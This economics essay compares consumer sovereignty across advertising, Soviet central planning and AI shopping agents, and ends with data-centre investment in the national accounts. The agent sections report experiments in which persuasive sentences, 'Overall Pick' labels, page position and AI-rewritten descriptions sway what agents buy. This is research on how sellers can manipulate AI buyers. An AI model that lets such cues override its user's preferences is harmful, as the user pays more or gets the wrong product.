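These effects are far larger than those of television, but the two are hard to compare. The experiment has no budget that a sponsor could raise by one per cent, so it can't give an elasticity. The stakes were also low. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of the book they had chosen, between 61 and 70 per cent took the dollar. Somebody who values a book at less than a dollar has little reason to resist a suggestion, like a shopper choosing between two nearly identical detergents. Persuading people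 who are buying a car or choosing a medical treatment would be a harder test.

The dollar offer also bears on Solow's question about total demand. Participants the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others, so persuasion changed which book they took but not how much they valued having a book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1 point in the search group. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it. They may have been content with it, but they never found out whether they would have liked another book more.

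Hayek replied to Galbraith that each seller is only one influence among many. This describes a supermarket shelf better than a conversation with a single adviser, such as a chatbot, in which the customer may never hear a rival's case. Rival sellers might still compete for the chatbot's recommendation, but they would do so by paying the company that runs it. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reviews several auction designs in which an advertiser's bid influences what appears in the answer.

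### Advertising in AI assistants

Salvi and colleagues report that by early 2026 major companies were already experimenting with sponsored content in AI systems, although the industry had earlier described advertising in chat as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". AI models are expensive to train and run, and their use has grown faster than their revenue, so advertising is an obvious way to close the gap. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 45 per cent of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23 per cent made a purchase with its help in December 2025.

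*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 56 per cent expected advertisements in AI answers within a year, but only 4 per cent found them acceptable and 65 per cent found them unacceptable. Their most common worry was trusting an answer without noticing the advertisement. The sample is too small to draw firm conclusions about the public, but the worry seems justified. In an experiment by Tang and colleagues (2025) with 179 participants, summarised in *LLMAdBench*, people often failed to recognise personalised advertisements in a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred answers that contained undisclosed ones. A company that judged its assistant by the ratings its answers received might therefore conclude that users don't mind the advertising.

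## The Soviet economy: shoppers who could choose but not direct production

Advertising can weaken consumers' influence by changing what they want. Soviet factories had little need to advertise, because they earned credit for their output whether or not anybody wanted it. Soviet shoppers could buy or refuse the goods on sale, but their decisions had little effect on what factories made next.

In a passage reprinted in Econlib's *Soviet Shoes* (2009), the journalist Scott Shane recounts that some of Moscow's longest queues in the last years of the Soviet Union were for shoes. Yet the country was the world's largest shoe producer. It made 800 million pairs a year, about three per person and three times as many as the United States. But the fit, comfort, design and mix of sizes were so far from what people wanted that they queued for hours to buy an occasional pair they liked, usually an imported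 one.

### Why factories could ignore their customers

Planners gave each factory a target, often a simple quantity, and managers' bonuses depended on meeting it. A manager told to make 100,000 pairs of shoes met his target by making them, even if 30,000 pairs stayed in a warehouse. Shane concludes that the factory's real consumer was the state.

The state also fixed retail prices. In the egg example, a falling price led farmers to produce less, but prices in Soviet shops did not change with demand. If people wanted more boots than the shop had, a queue formed, and if they wanted fewer, boots piled up. The staff could see the queues and the unsold boots, but neither changed what the factory earned.

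The Hungarian economist János Kornai explained in *Economics of Shortage* (1980) why losses didn't discipline factories either. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it has to close when it can't cover its costs, and a soft one if the state makes up the difference, for example with subsidies or cheap loans. A firm with a soft budget constraint can ignore what consumers want because losses won't force it to close.

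Soft budgets also cause shortages. A manager who doesn't have to worry about costs will take all the leather, steel and labour he can get, so factories' demand for these has almost no limit. According to Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), Kornai's central thesis was that capitalist economies constantly produce too much and centrally planned ones too little.

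Hayek had argued that planners could never gather all the knowledge they needed in one place. According to *Winning a Gamble with Communism* (Skidelsky, 2007), Kornai emphasised that planning gave people the wrong incentives. Shane's explanation of the shoes is closer to Hayek's, because he blames the lack of prices from which producers could learn what people wanted. But anybody in Moscow could see the queues, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

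### From unmet demand to unsold stock

Suppose a town's factory makes 1,000 pairs of warm boots and 1,000 pairs of thin shoes every autumn, and the state fixes one price for both. At that price, people want 1,500 pairs of boots and 600 pairs of shoes. The boots sell out and 500 people can't get a pair. If 300 of them buy thin shoes because they need something on their feet, the shops sell 900 pairs of shoes and have 100 left over.

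The shops have now sold 95 per cent of their stock, but 300 of the 1,900 sales went to people who wanted something else. Economists call this forced substitution, and it means the sales figure overstates how well production matches demand. If people want even fewer thin shoes, the factory will still make 1,000 pairs, so the production response is zero.

Each stage of this example appears in reports from the time. *Shoe shop shelves bare* (The Press, 1984) reports a Moscow newspaper's complaint that shoe shops in Kalinin, a city famous for its cobblers, had no sensible seasonal shoes for girls aged 10 to 15. The Los Angeles Times (1986) described women queuing in a shop where the only shoes visible from the front of the line were half-length boots. The CIA (1983) found shortages alongside surpluses, so people often had to buy goods other than those they most wanted. In the mid-1970s, Time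 reported that factories were still making millions of platform shoes and boots that had been in demand three years earlier but now had hardly any buyers.

Shops ordered clothes from factories, so shoppers' preferences could in principle have influenced production. Levashova (1971), in *Fashion and Economics*, an article in the Communist Party newspaper *Pravda*, explained why they mostly didn't. Women had begun to wear long skirts and coats, usually homemade. But the trade buyers who ordered for the shops knew little about new trends and often repeated the previous season's orders. They planned to order about 20 per cent of women's clothing in the long style, but not until 1972. Getting a new design's specifications and price approved then took months, and the official price lists made some clothes, such as lined suits, unprofitable to produce. Meanwhile, coats in the styles of the past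 two years were piling up in shops and warehouses.

Levashova wanted to sell small trial batches in specialist shops and use the results to plan mass production. Her design bureau had tried this with women's clothing and found it a good way to gauge demand. A planned economy could therefore have matched production to shoppers' preferences more closely than the Soviet one did, but factories would also have needed a reason to act on the results.

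### Planners' preferences and the consumption share

If consumers did not direct the Soviet economy, its leaders presumably did. The American economist Abram Bergson introduced the term "planners' preferences" for this idea in his 1961 study of Soviet national income. Economists could then analyse the Soviet economy as if it served the aims of the Party leadership, just as they treat a market economy as serving the wants of buyers. In principle, those aims could include benefits that individual shoppers ignore, such as cleaner air. Ericson, in *Planners' Preferences*, thinks that in practice they mostly reflected the interests of the dictator and later of the ruling elite, when the term wasn't just a way to rationalise decisions after the fact.

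That last doubt is serious, because a researcher who infers planners' preferences from what the economy produced will always find that the planners got what they wanted. Hutt's reply to Rothbard, that producers who refuse to sell are themselves consumers, had the same fault. The unsold coats suggest that the leaders' control was also limited, since it is hard to believe that any of them wanted warehouses full of old coats. They could decide how much of the economy's resources went to steel, weapons or clothing, but targets and price lists that served nobody's preferences determined much of the detail of what was made.

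The leaders' influence is easiest to see in the share of output that went to households. By Bergson's calculations, household consumption fell from about 80 per cent of output in 1928 to about 53 per cent in 1937, as the first two five-year plans moved resources into heavy industry and arms. In the American national accounts, the share was between 70 and 75 per cent in both 1929 and 1937. Around 1980, the Soviet share was a little over half by CIA estimates, even with free schooling and health care included, while private consumption alone was about 61 per cent of output in the United States.

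A low consumption share doesn't prove that consumers lacked influence, because people may want their country to invest or arm, as Hutt assumed they do in wartime. But Soviet households had no way to choose between consumption and steel. The share also counts shoes that someone bought reluctantly the same as shoes she wanted.

### What households would have bought

Economists usually learn what people want from what they buy at different prices. This method fails when shops run out of goods, because purchases then depend on what was available as well as what people wanted. The problem Elmer Working identified in estimating demand curves is worse here, since the purchases aren't even on the demand curve.

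To get around this, Collier's *The “Welfare Standard” and Soviet Consumers* used data from twelve Western market economies in 1975 to estimate how households divide their spending at given prices and incomes. Collier then used these estimates to calculate what Soviet households would have bought in 1976 with the same money, at the same official prices, if the shops had never run out of goods.

| Category | Actual spending per person (roubles) | Estimated spending with free choice (roubles) |
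|---|---|---|
| Food | 382 | 492 |
| Recreation | 62 | 92 |
| Housing | 43 | 61 |
| Drink | 149 | 67 |
| Clothing | 159 | 88 |
| Footwear | 40 | 26 |

Across Collier's fifteen spending categories, people would have spent about 234 of their 1,151 roubles, or a fifth, on something else. Collier thinks people spent money on things like drink because they couldn't spend it on housing. He also calculated "virtual prices", at which households would have freely chosen the goods they actually got. The virtual price of food was 38 per cent above the official price, and that of drink was less than half the official price.

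To measure the mismatch, Collier estimated how much a household would pay for the right to buy as much as it wanted at existing prices. He put the figure at about 12 per cent of the household's total spending, more than he found by the same method for Hungary, Poland, Romania or Yugoslavia in 1975.

These results depend on Soviet citizens having the same tastes as Westerners with the same real income. Some of the spending on drink may be due to Russians liking vodka more than the average household in Collier's sample did. He also assumed that every category had a price elasticity of −1 once households were compensated for the price change, which is unlikely to be right for both bread and furniture.

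In another way, the 12 per cent is probably too low, because Collier's categories don't distinguish a comfortable boot from a shoe in the wrong size. That is how people could spend more on footwear than they would have chosen to, as he found, and still queue for hours to buy it. The mismatch that Shane noticed was almost entirely within a single category.

### Queues, savings and free-market prices

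Outsiders also looked for more direct signs of demand that factories had ignored. In the CIA's *Soviet Reality Sans Potemkin*, an analyst recounts dressing shabbily and spending almost all her free time in Moscow posing as a customer in dozens of shops. Queues were the most visible sign, but their length is hard to interpret. According to Time, shortages were so common that people joined any queue they saw and then asked what it was for. One crowd near Red Square was buying an English-language textbook called *Animal Physiology*. The worst shortages might produce no queue, because people don't line up for goods that a shop never receives.

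People who can't find what they want may keep their money, so high savings can be a sign of unmet demand. The Los Angeles Times reported that savings accounts were bulging despite low pay. But CIA's *USSR*, a report on consumer policy under Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader from 1982 to 1984, concluded that excess purchasing power was a smaller problem than people generally believed. Forced substitution may help explain why. Somebody who buys the wrong shoes has spent the money, so savings can look normal even when production ignores what people want.

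Prices that the state didn't fix are more informative. Farmers could legally sell food from their private plots at whatever price buyers would pay, and The Wilson Quarterly (1985) reported that these prices were usually at least double those in state shops. The gap shows that people wanted more food, or better food, than the state shops supplied. But it overstates how far prices would have risen if the state had freed them all, because shoppers with money to spare were bidding for a small part of the supply. Purchases in these markets also did influence production, since the farmers kept what they earned.

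### Rising consumption without influence

Soviet consumption still grew a great deal. The Wilson Quarterly put average growth in consumption per person since 1950 at 3.4 per cent a year, enough to triple consumption. Siegelbaum and von Geldern write in *The Little Deal* that many citizens felt life was quietly improving in the early 1970s, with better-stocked grocery shops and private flats in place of crowded communal ones.

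Historians disagree about how far back the improvement goes. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), Robert Allen argued that consumption per person rose substantially during the 1930s, despite the famine of 1932–33, as people moved from villages to better-paid work in cities. Earlier work by Bergson and by Janet Chapman, who studied real wages, was much more pessimistic. The result depends heavily on which prices a researcher uses, and official prices can mislead. Donald Filtzer, as reported in *Stalin's Doctrine of Price Reductions during the Second World War*, argues that price cuts after the war made real wages look higher but fell mainly on expensive items like clothing and shoes, while food remained scarce.

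Even the amount people ate is disputed. The blog Nintil reviews several estimates, including the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's figure of 3,400 calories a day for 1975–77. The economist Vladimir Treml rejected that as too high and estimated 2,900 to 3,100 for 1970 and 3,000 to 3,300 for 1981.

Settling these disputes would not show how much influence consumers had, because a household's consumption can triple without the household gaining any more say over what factories make. If Allen is right, planners gave households more because the plan allowed it, or because better-fed workers produce more.

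### The price rise of 1962

Soviet consumers did influence policy when they frightened the government. On 1 June 1962, the state raised meat prices by about 30 per cent and butter prices by about 25 per cent. That day, workers went on strike at a locomotive factory in the southern city of Novocherkassk, where managers had recently cut piece rates. The next day, soldiers fired on a crowd of protesters and killed about two dozen people. Courts later sentenced seven others to death.

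The government crushed the protest but did not raise the state price of meat or butter again for nearly thirty years. In that sense the protesters changed its policy. But the frozen price made shortages worse as incomes rose, because people could afford more meat than farms supplied. A government also learns very little from a riot about what people want. It can learn that meat costs too much, but not whether people would rather have more chicken and less pork.

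Fear of unrest probably affected output too. Later Soviet leaders spent heavily on farming and imported large amounts of grain. In the CIA's *USSR Review*, analysts judged that the leaders' efforts to manage food shortages had probably contained a potentially serious threat to social stability in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Soviet consumers therefore had some influence over the food supply, but very little over the style of a coat, which was unlikely to cause unrest.

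### Early signs and hidden ones

Unsold goods were a warning sign more than 25 years before the Soviet Union collapsed, in a decade of rapidly rising consumption. In 1964, a Soviet economic newspaper reported that 150,000 people visited GUM, Moscow's big department store, every day, but only 50,000 bought anything. According to the summary in Papers Past's *Troubles Come Out In The Russian Wash*, the others could afford to buy but couldn't find what they wanted. Stocks of unsold clothes in Russia's shops had reached nearly £1,150 million by mid-1963.

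Signs of discontent outside the shops were slower to appear and harder to interpret. A CIA study of consumer discontent listed migration, frequent job changes and a falling birth rate. All of these have other causes, and birth rates were falling in many richer countries too. The analysts also thought that rising living standards had raised people's expectations, so the slowdown of the 1970s caused considerable bitterness. By this account, discontent reflects the gap between what people get and what they expect, so it could stay low for years even while production did not respond to their wants.

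The government hid some of the most useful evidence. It kept the killings in Novocherkassk secret until the late 1980s. According to *Household budget data and consumption trends*, it published household budget surveys in the 1920s and again in the 1960s, but not in the decades between, which included the famine and the war. Time's *Why the Bear's Cupboards Are Bare* reported that under Mikhail Gorbachev the government stopped publishing monthly economic statistics for the first time in two decades. By then a rouble was officially worth $1.60, but only about 20 cents on the black market.

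## AI shopping agents: whether a delegate's purchases follow its user's preferences

An AI shopping agent chooses or buys products on someone's behalf. A user might ask for a good stapler, and the agent reads the listings, picks one and, if it has permission, pays. Producers could then respond to purchases that users might not have chosen themselves. The opposite problem arose in the Soviet Union, where shoppers chose what to buy but their choices barely affected what factories made.

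When agents do the shopping, producers face the agents' demand curve. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) derives this curve by adding up what each agent is willing to pay, as economists do for people. A producer can't tell from its sales whether the users would have chosen differently. Users are like Rothenberg's patient, whose sovereignty depends on the doctor's goals. Agents add a link to the chain from preferences to production, between what the user wants and what the agent buys. Researchers can measure this link unusually well, because they can send the same agent through the same shop thousands of times and change one thing at a time.

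### How much buying agents do

Agents still do very little of the buying. In late November 2026, a manager at the software company Salesforce said that only about 8 per cent of shoppers had ever used an agent to make a purchase, according to KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Salesforce* (2026) reports a Salesforce survey of more than 2,500 people in four English-speaking countries, in which 31 per cent had tried a personal AI agent and 19 per cent of those, or about 6 per cent of everyone surveyed, had used it at the payment stage. Some 73 per cent were not ready to trust an agent with their card details. The 8 and 6 per cent figures count people who have used an agent this way at least once, so agents' share of all purchases is probably much smaller.

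Using AI for advice before buying is more common than letting it make the purchase. Salesforce says that one in five shoppers now starts a search in a tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to American retail sites through links in AI services rose by 91 per cent in a year, and that these visits were 72 per cent more likely than others to end in a purchase. But Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) notes that Adobe doesn't give AI's share of visits or revenue, and that Adobe sells a product for tracking how brands appear in AI answers.

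By contrast, Quantum Metric, another analytics firm, found that 3.01 per cent of visits from AI services ended in a purchase in the five days before Cyber Monday, against 3.82 per cent of all retail visits, according to etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026). Automated agents also placed far fewer orders than people did. The best evidence about agents' purchases therefore comes from experiments in artificial shops.

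### What agents choose when nobody tells them what to want

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a simulated online shop called ACES. Its results page shows eight products in two rows of four, copied from real Amazon listings for products such as staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. The agent gets a picture of the page and an instruction to buy something that would suit a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews, and labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", so a change in what the agent buys must come from the change to the page.

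They then estimated how much each feature raises or lowers a product's chance of being selected. The table shows these effects for a product that the agent would otherwise buy 10 per cent of the time. The rows for price and position are calculated from the study's coefficients.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10 per cent higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
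| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

The price elasticity for a product with a small market share was about −1.6 for the first two models and −2.2 for the third. These values are ordinary, since the median for the 288 brands in the television study was also about −1.6. A firm that looked only at its price elasticity might therefore not notice that agents had replaced its customers.

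The agents' choices depended partly on a product's position on the page, which has little to do with what a user wants. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly helped. The effect remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain list of product data, so it doesn't come from how the models process images.

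Market shares depended on which model did the shopping. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45 per cent of the time, while the other two models bought it about 25 per cent of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially, and the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. To a manufacturer, such an update would look like a sudden change in consumers' tastes, even though those tastes had stayed the same.

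These shares describe the models' defaults, because the instruction stated no preferences. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may differ. In tests with a single correct answer, newer models did better. The latest ones in the study almost always followed instructions about budget, colour or brand, though GPT-4.1 still failed to choose the cheapest of several identical products about 9 per cent of the time when prices differed only slightly.

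### Agents compared with people

A bias towards the top row would matter less if people had the same bias to the same degree. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' choices with people's, using ABxLab, a system that alters a shop's web pages before the agent sees them. Each agent looked at two similar products and put one in the basket. In some trials, one product's page carried an extra sentence saying, for example, that it was a best seller or that experts recommended it. The researchers tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials and gave the same pairs to 30 people, who made 50 choices each.

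For people, a higher rating raised the chance of selection by 5 percentage points, a lower price by 9 points and the extra sentence by 10 points. Only the effect of the extra sentence was statistically significant. For most models, a higher rating raised the chance by between 30 and 80 points. Price usually had the second-largest effect, but when the two products had the same rating, one model chose the cheaper product 93 points more often.

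Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more susceptible than people. However, the human sample is small, and part of the gap may come from averaging. If half of a group chooses by price and the other half by rating, the group responds only moderately to either, even if each person follows a strict rule. Copies of one model all follow much the same rule, so their average response is close to each copy's. To the extent that averaging explains the gap, the study shows that agents are more alike than people, which can matter more for a market than how biased each agent is.

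### Putting a price on a seller's sentence

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure how much a seller gains by adding one sentence to a product's description. They show a shopping agent two matched products, one with the extra sentence, and raise that product's price in steps until the agent chooses it only half the time. The premium at that point is the sentence's price-equivalent. Each product appears first in half the trials and carries the sentence in half, so the order and the products don't affect the result.

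For GPT-4o, the study's main model, a sentence calling a pair of headphones the best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers, had a price-equivalent of 12.9 per cent, meaning the seller could charge about $147 instead of $130 and still win half the sales against matched headphones at $130. At equal prices, the sentence would increase the product's sales about as much as an 11 per cent price cut, without saving the user any money.

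Counting how often a sentence wins at equal prices misses these differences. The best-seller claim won every time, but a neutral factual sentence also won nearly every time, although its price-equivalent was only 2 per cent. The table gives the percentages for headphones and three of the models.

| Sentence in the description | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
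| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 |
| Number one best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 |
| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 0 or less | 0 |

A model can have a large price-equivalent because the sentence has a strong effect or because price has a weak one. If a product's attractiveness is β times the logarithm of its price (β is negative), plus γ when it has the sentence, the premium g that cancels the sentence's effect satisfies

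γ = |β| × ln(1 + g), so g = e^(γ/|β|) − 1.

For the "Overall Pick" label in ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 had γ = 1.06 and |β| = 1.62, which gives a premium of 92 per cent. That figure depends on the fitted curve, whereas Buecheler and colleagues observe the crossing point directly. In their study, Amazon's Nova Micro still chose the product with the best-seller claim at more than twice the other's price, mostly because it barely responded to price.

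A large price-equivalent doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake, because a product that 100,000 people bought may well be better than one nobody mentions, and a sensible person might pay more for it. The clearest errors occur when an agent treats two descriptions of the same fact differently. GPT-4o accepted a 22 per cent premium for headphones that 9 out of 10 buyers keep over headphones that 1 out of 10 buyers return, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted no premium.

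The percentages are rough. The study ran 113,472 trials, but each condition used only six pairs of products, and results for the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10 per cent to more than 26 per cent from pair to pair. Rewording the task moved some results by up to 8 percentage points. The ranking of weak and strong best-seller claims was stable.

Sellers can exploit weaknesses in how AI agents choose products. Allouah and colleagues had one AI model rewrite a product's description to appeal to another, without inventing features. In three quarters of cases this made no significant difference, but in the rest the product gained a lot of market share, including 22 percentage points for one mousepad. In Rothenberg's terms, a description that sways only the agent deflects the arrow without moving the target, because the user's preferences stay the same but she gets a different product.

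### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, distinguish two kinds of harm from shopping agents' mistakes. An agent that misjudges its user buys the wrong things at current prices, which hurts that user. If agents' mistakes also move prices, the prices no longer reflect what people want, and producers everywhere get the wrong signal. Hadfield and Koh argue that the second harm doesn't arise if each buyer is too small to affect prices and the agents' errors are independent and average to zero.

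Suppose 1,000 people each buy one loaf of bread a day through an agent. White and rye cost the same, and 600 people want white while 400 want rye. The agents make mistakes independently, with a 10 per cent chance of buying rye for someone who wants white and a 15 per cent chance of buying white for someone who wants rye. On average, 60 people who want white get rye and 60 who want rye get white, so the bakers still sell about 600 white loaves and 400 rye. On about two days in three, the number of white loaves sold is within 10 of 600. The bakers can therefore tell from their sales roughly how many people want each bread, although about 120 people a day get the wrong one.

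Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, which tends to pick the loaf at the top of the page, and the top loaf is white. Everybody who wants white gets it, but 30 per cent of those who want rye get white too. Again 120 people get the wrong loaf, but the bakers now sell 720 white loaves and 280 rye, and will bake in those proportions. With a million buyers, the random variation would shrink to a fraction of a per cent of sales, but the bakers would still bake a fifth more white bread than people want.

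If an update then makes the model favour rye to the same degree, 30 per cent of the people who want white bread get rye, and white sales drop from 720 to 420 overnight. Even a bias that averages to zero over many updates would mislead bakers about what people want after each one.

Shopping agents can distort total demand even when their errors are independent. Suppose 600 people want white bread and 400 want rye, and each person's agent has a 10 per cent chance of buying the wrong loaf. On average, 60 people who want white would get rye and 40 who want rye would get white, so bakers would sell 580 white loaves and 420 rye. Errors like these make minority tastes look more common than they are, while agents that always buy the most popular product hide those tastes entirely.

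The evidence suggests that shopping agents share errors. In ACES, each model had its own consistent bias, and all three favoured the top row. Reusens and colleagues expect agents' demand to vary less than people's, because a few companies train similar models on largely overlapping text. The condition that each buyer is small is also doubtful. If one company's model chooses for a fifth of all shoppers, its bias affects prices as a single large buyer would, even if each shopper buys little.

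### Changing the preference and holding the shop fixed

The natural test of an agent is the same as the test of a market. Change what the user wants, keep everything in the shop the same, and see how far the purchases change. Let a(w, s) be the share of agents that buy a product when their users state preference w in shop s, and h(w, s) the share of those users who would choose it themselves after looking through the whole shop. The agent's response to a change from w to w′ is then

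R = [a(w′, s) − a(w, s)] / [h(w′, s) − h(w, s)].

If R is 1, purchases change as much as the users would have changed them. If it is 0, users have no influence, and if it is above 1, purchases change by more than the users would have changed them. In the bread example, suppose 100 people switch from rye to white. With independent errors, each person's chance of getting white rises from 15 to 90 per cent, so sales of white rise by 75 and R is 0.75. With the shared bias towards white, the chance rises from 30 to 100 per cent, and R is 0.70.

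The two results are almost the same, although the bakers make the right bread in one case and too much white bread in the other. The test measures whether purchases follow changes in preferences, so it can't detect a constant bias. Detecting one requires a second comparison, between a and h for the same preference. Here, a is 720 white loaves and h is 600, the number people want.

The effect on output is R times the production response. If R is 0.7 and bakers cut production by 0.8 loaves for each loaf that buyers stop wanting, output falls by 0.56 loaves for each person who stops wanting one. The production response would have to be calculated from the agents' price elasticity, because agents would now decide how many of the cheaper loaves to buy.

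Two experiments come close to testing whether agents' purchases follow their users' preferences. Cherep and colleagues gave six models a sentence about the user, for example that she was on a tight budget or didn't trust experts, and kept the products the same. When the user distrusted experts, an expert's recommendation had almost no effect. When she valued experts highly, the agents followed the recommendation almost every time and mostly ignored price and rating. Allouah and colleagues found that telling agents to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to price and less sensitive to the "Overall Pick" label.

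Agents therefore respond to what users tell them, but perhaps too strongly. A person on a tight budget may still pay fifty cents more for a kettle with much better reviews. If stating a tight budget made agents choose the cheaper kettle 80 percentage points more often, but made users themselves choose it only 30 points more often, R, the ratio of the two effects, would be 2.7. The actual R can't be calculated from either study, because neither asked people with the same stated preferences to choose for themselves.

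Users state only part of what they want. Someone who asks for a stapler may not mention that she hates bright colours, and the agent's defaults decide whatever she leaves out. Hadfield and Koh compare such a request to a contract, which can't cover every situation. Researchers could measure the value users lose as Waldfogel did for gifts, by comparing how much people value an agent's purchases with how much they value their own, per dollar spent.

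### What the seller learns

A user can reduce this problem by telling the agent more about herself, but the seller may learn this information too. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had an AI agent shop for headphones by talking to an AI seller offering five pairs, priced from about $50 to $400. The buying agent's instructions described a person without giving a budget. The six descriptions ranged from a hard-up graduate student to a serious audiophile, and the researchers had matched each to a maximum price between $50 and $500. Another AI agent then read the conversation and guessed the most the buyer would pay.

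The guesses rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar in the researchers' figures, from an average of $88 for the student to $510 for the audiophile. Removing every phrase that revealed who the buyer was lowered the increase only to 93 cents, because the agent's questions were enough to identify the buyer. When the agent instead had a confidential budget in dollars and no description of the buyer, the guesses rose by only 21 cents per dollar.

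The study is good evidence that a user's preferences reach the seller through the agent, but it measured conversations, not purchases. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the buyer, the seller and the reader, which may have made the conversations easier to interpret. The seller had instructions to be honest and not to push expensive products, so the experiment doesn't show whether sellers would use the information. If they used it to set prices, a consultant willing to pay $200 for $150 headphones might have to pay nearly $200. Production could still follow people's preferences, but sellers would keep most of the benefit.

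### Whether agents make buyers stronger

The main argument for shopping agents is that they make it easier to compare products. A person buying a kettle may compare three, whereas an agent could compare three hundred and check the price of each in every shop, so firms with high prices would lose more customers. By Lerner's formula, if a product costs $10 to make and agents change its price elasticity from −2 to −2.5, the most profitable price drops from $20 to $16.67. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model by Dai and Koh in which even agents' mistakes can lower prices, by enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes.

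In ABxLab, most AI shopping agents responded more strongly than people to a lower price. In ACES, a "Sponsored" label reduced a product's chance of selection at a given position, so the label gave sellers no advantage apart from any gained through a better position. Agents may also help smaller firms. About a third of shoppers told Salesforce that AI tools often introduce them to new brands, and etailment reports that, at shops using the Shopify platform, orders through AI services came from new customers almost twice as often as orders through other online channels. But people choose whether to use these tools, and those who do may already be more willing to try new brands.

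The experiments hardly test the central claim about wider search, because ACES offered eight products and ABxLab two. Price elasticities in ACES were similar to people's, which doesn't suggest much tougher competition. Wider search also helps only if the agent knows what to look for. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. In the model, when compatibility depends on enough qualities, a person does better by meeting two people than by letting a slightly inaccurate clone search an unlimited number. This problem is more likely to arise in choosing a flat or a doctor, where many qualities matter, than in buying toothpaste.

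Agents could also reveal demand for goods that nobody sells yet. A shopper who asks an agent for rye bread may get white if nobody sells rye. If agents became common, the companies that run them would have a record of these unmet requests, but bakers would benefit only if the companies shared it.

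## Data centres and households, 2025-2026: who the output is for

Shopping agents and other AI systems run in data centres, which American companies are building very quickly. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of what a country produces). Households don't buy data centres, but companies may be building them because they expect people to pay for the results. National accounts, the statistics behind GDP, show who bought each year's output but much less about whom it will serve.

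### How much of output households buy

Statisticians sort output by its last buyer, a classification they call final demand:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M.

GDP is the sum of household consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. In the third quarter of 2026, American households spent at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion, according to the first official estimate in FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCEC)* (2026). Furman's figures imply a GDP of about $33.6 trillion, so household spending was about two thirds of GDP.

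Household spending had grown by nearly $1.3 trillion in a year, more than the whole yearly cost of the data-centre buildout. Over half of that growth was inflation. Consumer prices rose 3.6 per cent in the year to September (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), so real growth was about 2.4 per cent. Households as a group are therefore still consuming more while companies build data centres, although they might have consumed more still without them.

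The consumption share can overstate or understate how much output is for households. In FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), it reaches 81.8 per cent in 1932, near the bottom of the Great Depression, because investment had collapsed. It also leaves out new flats, which count as investment even though families will live in them.

### What the buildout adds to American output

If a company buys $10 million of servers from a factory in Mexico, investment and imports each rise by $10 million, and American GDP doesn't change. If the company also pays an American firm $1 million to install them, GDP rises by $1 million.

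Data centres add much less to American growth than companies spend on them, because companies import most of the equipment. After subtracting technology imports, technology investment added 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points to annualised growth in the first three quarters of 2025, while household consumption added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). The forecasting firm Capital Economics estimated that AI investment added about 0.3 points in 2025 as a whole (CBS News, *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*, 2026).

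The latest figures are similar. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which Brown attributes partly to AI investment. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Spending on data centres was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, and Furman assumed that companies imported three quarters of it. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, he estimated that the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent.

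These figures are approximate because official statistics have no category for AI. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, find that computing equipment, software and data-centre construction make up a third of business investment, but this share includes payroll software and office laptops.

Subtracting imports is right for measuring what Americans produced. The $840 billion, which includes imports, is the better figure for finding out whom production serves, because the Mexican factory could have made something else.

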